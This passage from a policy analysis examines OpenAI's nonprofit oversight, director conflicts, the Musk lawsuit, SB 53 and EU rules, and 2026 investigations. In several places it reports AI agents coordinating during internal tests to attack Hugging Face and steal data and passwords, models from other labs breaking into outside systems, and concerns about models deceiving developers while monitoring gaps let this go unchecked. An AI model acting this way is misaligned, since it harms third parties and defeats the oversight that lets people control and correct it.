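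### Christiano and the overlapping boards

On 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed the hack, OpenAI announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, were joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. Kolter was then the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors not on the PBC's board, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director.

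The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop one of the main methods for training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded a research center on AI alignment. The nonprofit now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the for-profit company's board.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners critical of OpenAI published in October, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a publicity move during the uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less outspoken about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable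 level. He added that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices. California later quoted his warning about catastrophic loss of control in its lawsuit, which names the nonprofit as a defendant.

Christiano also joined the SSC, where he may have more influence than he does as one of eleven directors. The committee needs someone who can judge the data it requests, and he has spent years studying how models might deceive the people testing them. But every director except Kolter and Christiano also serves on the PBC's board. If the committee's four members from 2025 have all stayed, three of its five members now have duties to the company whose releases they review.

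Christiano asked the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is too early to judge his appointment by that standard, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee has done since he joined.

### Who works for the committee?

The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain found that the announced hires work on grants and general operations, and found no public evidence that anyone is assigned to help the SSC. By September, the nonprofit had no chief executive of its own.

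If the committee had five members who each gave it one day a week, together they would do about as much work as one full-time employee, while about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. The directors could read a summary and ask good questions about a planned release, but they would need a lot of help to examine how OpenAI runs its internal tests or to check the company's account of an incident involving 70,000 messages.

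The agreement that sets out the PBC's support for the nonprofit is secret, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about, perhaps from the company's own safety staff. Help from those staff would give the committee expertise but not much independence.

OpenAI's leaders also seem to think of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation introduces its work on its website through three priority programs, including ones on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit doesn't need its own laboratory, but if the PBC alone ensures safety, it isn't clear what the SSC is for.

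### Directors' business interests

*Not For Private Gain* listed six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The table combines that list with the larger holdings reported in the *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Director | Business interest |
|---|---|
| Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy |
| Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
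| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, a major customer, and holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion data center fund |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Vince | Runs BNY, a customer |

All six sit on the PBC's board, which had nine members in September. The restructuring agreements require a majority of that board to be independent. If only employees count as dependent, eight of the nine are independent, because only Altman works for OpenAI. If these business ties also count, only three are independent and OpenAI has broken the agreements. The PBC's directors themselves decide which definition applies to them.

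The ties create different incentives. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models would suffer if one of them leaked customers' data, so its chief executive has some reason to want caution. Shares in OpenAI's suppliers are more worrying, because suppliers earn more when OpenAI grows faster and buys more chips and electricity. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the company, about two months after the agreements.

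Critics call this self-dealing. Altman rejected Musk's claims of wrongdoing and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested, according to a passage on the trial in Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. Recusal is sensible for a single contract, but it works less well for decisions about how fast OpenAI should train models. Those decisions affect demand for chips and power across the whole industry, and Altman can't stay out of them and still run the company.

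### The missing annual report

In September, Not For Private Gain found no annual report on the PBC's progress toward its mission, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. If the first year ran from the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, the report is more than five weeks late. OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026, or that it cannot report on 2026 until the year is over.

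A delay of a few weeks would matter little by itself, but the report is the public's best chance of learning whether the nonprofit's powers work. The coalition wants the report to cover when the committee delayed models, how it learned about safety incidents, how many staff it has, what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing how any model works.

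### OpenAI's case

OpenAI can make a reasonable case that its new structure is working. The SSC asked for delays and got them, and no one can show that the old board had that much control over releases. The nonprofit still appoints the PBC's directors. OpenAI met the deadline for a second separate director by choosing a respected safety researcher who doubts that the industry is on a safe path. After the hack, it published a detailed technical report and let outsiders investigate. In November, it announced its first embedded assessors.

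The company can also fairly point out that Anthropic and Meta have different structures, yet their models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests that year. It would be odd to blame OpenAI's nonprofit for a problem shared by several leading developers. The coalition replies that OpenAI's incident was worse, because many agents coordinated their work and staff had noticed the problem early but did not fix it properly. The second point is the stronger criticism of OpenAI's oversight, since a committee with good information could have insisted on a proper fix.

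The hack makes OpenAI's defense of the overlapping boards less convincing. Most of the nonprofit's directors had been on the PBC's board for months when the warnings appeared, yet there is no sign that any of them knew about the warnings. If sharing directors didn't get that information to the nonprofit, it created the conflict of interest without providing much of the promised benefit.

Based on the public evidence, the nonprofit has probably restrained OpenAI's model releases a little. Nobody has shown that it restrained the company's internal testing before July 2026.

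### What a share offering could change

AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for a public share offering. In August its finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. An offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which rests on its Class N shares.

But an offering of new shares would shrink the nonprofit's ordinary stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3% (26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852). If OpenAI then sold new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to about 20%. Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would then require about 83% of the other shares, which is less than the 90% required in October 2025 but still hard to reach.

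A public share price would probably change directors' incentives more than the lost votes would. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2% in a day, the company would lose about $17 billion on paper, and the nonprofit nearly $4 billion. Directors must ignore shareholders' losses in safety decisions, but they would see those losses in the news, and some directors would own shares. Investors may not always punish caution, though. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced its delay.

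Going public could also strengthen oversight. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks and large deals with their own directors, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. OpenAI would find it harder to say nothing about a major safety incident. When the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, it put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Employees of a listed OpenAI could eventually sell their shares on the open market, so a future dismissal would not have that effect, although the share price might still fall.

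Critics want California to act before an offering makes changes harder. In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked the state's attorney general to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether its board was independent enough, according to the Economic Security Project. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N shares and the SSC's contractual rights would survive. The contract needs particular attention because its parties, the nonprofit and the PBC, have nearly the same directors. Investors in an offering will want to know how easily the committee can delay a product, so OpenAI may have to disclose what it has not yet made public.

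## Can courts, regulators or laws enforce these commitments?

Musk's lawsuit was the biggest attempt so far to make a court enforce OpenAI's founding promises, and it failed because he sued too late. He had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they used charitable donations for other purposes. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to reject the case on the first question, whether he had sued in time.

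### What the court left undecided

Musk filed the suit on 5 August 2024 and had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI therefore set out to prove that any harm had happened before 5 August 2021. The American Bazaar gives different cut-off dates for the other two claims, August 2022 and November 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit cap. (On paper, the cap lasted until 2025.)

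The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and would have dismissed the case on the spot.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive rather than technical. He has a point, because the jurors had to reject Musk's account of when the harm occurred or when he learned of it. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was also right that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity's purpose.

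The court also never decided what the remedy would have been. Musk wanted Altman off the board, the for-profit structure unwound and any damages paid to the charity. The clerk announced the verdict just after Musk's expert had begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations.

The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His chances look poor because appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, Professor Shubha Ghosh says such findings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

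Deadlines for suing are especially a problem when a company weakens a promise gradually. OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019, agreed in 2023 to let the profit cap grow, and removed the cap in 2025. Someone who sued in 2019 would have been told that the charity was still in full control and nothing bad had happened yet, but anyone who waited until the harm was obvious might be told that it had begun years earlier and the deadline had passed.

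### Who can enforce a charity's purpose?

An ordinary company's shareholders can sue if its directors misuse its money. A charity has no owners, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so no individual has a much better claim than anyone else to speak for them. If every beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its money fighting lawsuits from thousands of people with different ideas about its mission.

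American law makes the state attorney general the public's representative in overseeing charities. A charity's directors can usually sue as well, and sometimes so can a person with a special interest, such as a donor who attached conditions to a gift. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person to sue on the state's behalf. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission can write to the attorney general but usually can't sue the charity.

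Attorneys general have other advantages over a plaintiff like Musk. They can demand documents before they sue, and California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most claims over charitable assets. They also don't own a competing AI company. Musk does, and that made it easy for OpenAI to portray his suit as an attack by a rival.

This system's weakness is that it depends on one elected official in each state, who has many other charities to supervise and may prefer a settlement to a long trial. Bonta and Jennings used their power to obtain the restructuring agreements, but in return they agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. It would now be awkward for either of them to argue that the whole deal was a breach of trust, so they are more likely to enforce particular terms.

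### Promises as statements to consumers

A safety promise can become enforceable even if the company never meant it as a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

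Privacy policies show how a voluntary commitment can become enforceable. No general federal law required American websites to have one, but once a company published a policy, the FTC could treat a false statement in it as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

The FTC would find many AI safety commitments harder to enforce. A company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, so Anthropic's open withdrawal of its promise to pause would be hard to challenge. A deceptive promise must also be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on Superalignment was specific, but probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. The FTC also generally can't fine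 a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it, as it did with Facebook.

A false statement about current practice is a better target for enforcement. A company that says it monitors its models for misbehavior, but doesn't monitor the ones doing dangerous work, may be misleading people about a fact. The drawback is that a company's safest response is to say less, or to say it so vaguely that nobody can prove it false.

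### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

California, New York and the European Union require AI companies to have safety policies. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. They must report on each new model when they release it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties on similar companies.

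The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
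| Safety policy | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Follow, and give to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
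| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | No specific protection | EU whistleblower law applies |

The American penalties are tiny for companies this size. If a delay would cost $400 million, as in the example near the start, a company would need to expect 400 maximum fines under SB 53 before obeying became cheaper than paying. European fines can reach 3% of revenue, which is $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue. A fine that large would alone make a $400 million delay worthwhile if the chance of being fined were above about 44%. But the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, and it hasn't shown how willing it is to do so.

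A finding that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a safety law, would damage its reputation with customers and governments, and investors would read about it before a share offering. Breaking a law can therefore harm a company much more than the fine does, but only if somebody proves the breach.

SB 53 helps with that by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report a substantial danger to the attorney general, the federal government or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. This improves on the exit agreements OpenAI was still using in early 2024. But SB 53 doesn't protect staff who talk to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would probably not have helped Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Other employment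 laws might have.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Under SB 53, a company that doesn't follow its published framework breaks the law. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against some of OpenAI's practices, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in hacking ability, which it had not done for any earlier model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

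OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that were good at hacking and could also work independently for long periods. Its indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work independently for that long.

OpenAI's reading might be sensible as safety policy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of its task is less likely to cause trouble by itself. But the company explained what its rule meant only when the rule was about to become inconvenient, and it used its own tests to decide whether the exception applied. California's attorney general does not appear to have taken OpenAI to court over the release, so nobody with authority has said who was right.

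When a law requires companies to follow their own policies, they can use any vagueness in those policies as a legal defense. Under SB 53, OpenAI had to defend its decision as lawful and not just as reasonable, but the law gave it little reason to write its policies more clearly.

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation about Astra that September. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than a dispute about the meaning of a clause, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

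### Does legal liability make companies promise less?

In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote the policy to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and left the Preparedness Framework in place. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI now risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, which the coalition calls a "watered-down version" of the old one.

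| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical abilities | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers, thresholds and safeguards | Doesn't have this responsibility |
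| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The last row matters most because OpenAI's worst known accident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, happened during internal tests. The policy that carries legal penalties mostly leaves out such situations. It presumably addresses them to some extent, because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models.

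Similarly, GovAI notes that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't the document it wrote for regulators.

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise little. It punishes a company for breaking a promise in its framework but sets almost no minimum for how strict the promises must be, so adding a strict clause creates a risk of fines that the company can avoid by leaving it out. Any competent lawyer would advise the company to keep its ambitions in a separate document from its legal obligations.

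OpenAI also had more innocent reasons to write a new policy. The European regulator was about to gain the power to impose fines, and the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, was older than both SB 53 and the final EU code. Companies often keep internal standards above the legal minimum, and doing so is not in itself dishonest. OpenAI also followed the fuller framework that August, when it slowed work on Astra because of a threshold at which the legal version does not commit it to stop.

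So liability seems to have led OpenAI to keep its stricter promises where the penalties don't apply, rather than withdraw them. This is still a loss for anyone who hoped SB 53 would make the Preparedness Framework legally binding, and that fuller document may now get less attention. OpenAI had said it would review the Framework at least once a year, but the text was 17 months old when Not For Private Gain examined it, and it still didn't mention that the company had split into a nonprofit and a PBC.

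OpenAI may still face some liability, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements isn't limited to the legal framework. If OpenAI tells the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework and doesn't, a prosecutor could argue that the claim itself broke the law. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court yet.

Legislators could remove the incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards. If SB 53 required every large developer to test models before using them internally, a company would gain nothing by leaving that promise out of its framework. But the legislature would then have to define good testing, and it relied on companies' own frameworks partly because nobody was sure how to do that.

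### The investigations of 2026

The Hugging Face hack led to the first serious government attempts to hold an AI company responsible for what it had said about safety. SB 53 played little part in them at first. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to the hack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It includes a company's loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and the agents stole data and passwords.

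California's attorney general used his broader powers instead. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a formal investigation of the hack and a subpoena that Bonta served on OpenAI at the end of September. Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

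California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction, which could let a judge tell OpenAI how to run its tests.

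AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes two grounds for the suit, which are that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and that it created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right everyone shares, such as safety or health. California used this theory against companies that had promoted lead paint, and three of them agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI promised anything, so it can cover harm that no policy mentions.

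The deception claim depends on what OpenAI said. Its March 2026 account of how it monitored internal agents may have been misleading, since it didn't monitor the tests that led to the attack. Whether it was depends on the exact wording and what readers would have understood. No court has ruled on any of California's claims, and most accidents look foreseeable in hindsight. But a voluntary statement about safety may now cost OpenAI money, which the White House pledges never did.

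The FTC is at an earlier stage and does not appear to have accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating since the summer. Axios reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and that it planned to make top executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

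On the same day as the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Families and teenagers use ChatGPT directly, so it should be easier to show that they relied on a safety claim about it than on a promise about catastrophic risk.

The US government was still collecting voluntary commitments while it investigated AI labs. News of the FTC's inquiry came a day after leading technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The two policies can support each other, because each new public promise gives the FTC another statement to check. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a body set up to deal with advanced AI. If the administration's priorities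 change, the investigation could quietly end.

### Could the companies commit together?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on. A joint promise would solve that problem, but antitrust law might forbid it. US law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products can look a lot like an agreement to limit supply.

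This risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

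The subscribers have a difficult case, because saying similar things in public isn't the same as making an agreement. Each company could have supported a slowdown for its own reasons. But the companies can't dismiss the risk by pointing to their good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was bad.

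An agreement among AI companies to pause training for six months would probably carry much more antitrust risk than an agreement to share methods for testing models. That risk explains why companies might avoid agreeing to a pause, but it is a poor excuse for not sharing testing methods. Antitrust law also doesn't stop one company from pausing alone, so it can't explain why Anthropic withdrew a promise that never required its rivals' consent. A law that required every developer to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

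### Did voluntary commitments lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments say that even weak ones were useful because they became law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and within about two years California had made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators could see what a framework looked like, and companies that already had one could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. Without these examples, legislators would have found it harder to write a law about dangers that hadn't yet appeared.

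Critics say that companies used voluntary commitments to argue that laws were unnecessary or should be weaker, and there is some direct evidence for this. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed.

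The history of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, supports both sides. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire independent auditors, and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that after the Hugging Face hack OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had also opposed. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI's proposals included shutdown controls and independent audits, two of the main requirements of SB 1047, which it had helped to defeat two years earlier.

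SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack, but auditors could have asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring its most capable agents during tests. The delay removed that check, but it is much less clear that voluntary commitments caused the delay. Newsom's main stated objection was that SB 1047 singled out the largest models without considering how people would use them, and companies could have lobbied just as hard without signing a pledge. Even SB 1047, the stricter bill, borrowed from voluntary frameworks by relying on each developer to write its own safety protocol.

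There is therefore better evidence that commitments shaped the laws than that they delayed them. But legislators also copied the frameworks' main weakness, since under SB 53 the company still decides which dangers require it to stop. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules, making misleading statements or failing to file reports, but generally not for writing weak rules.
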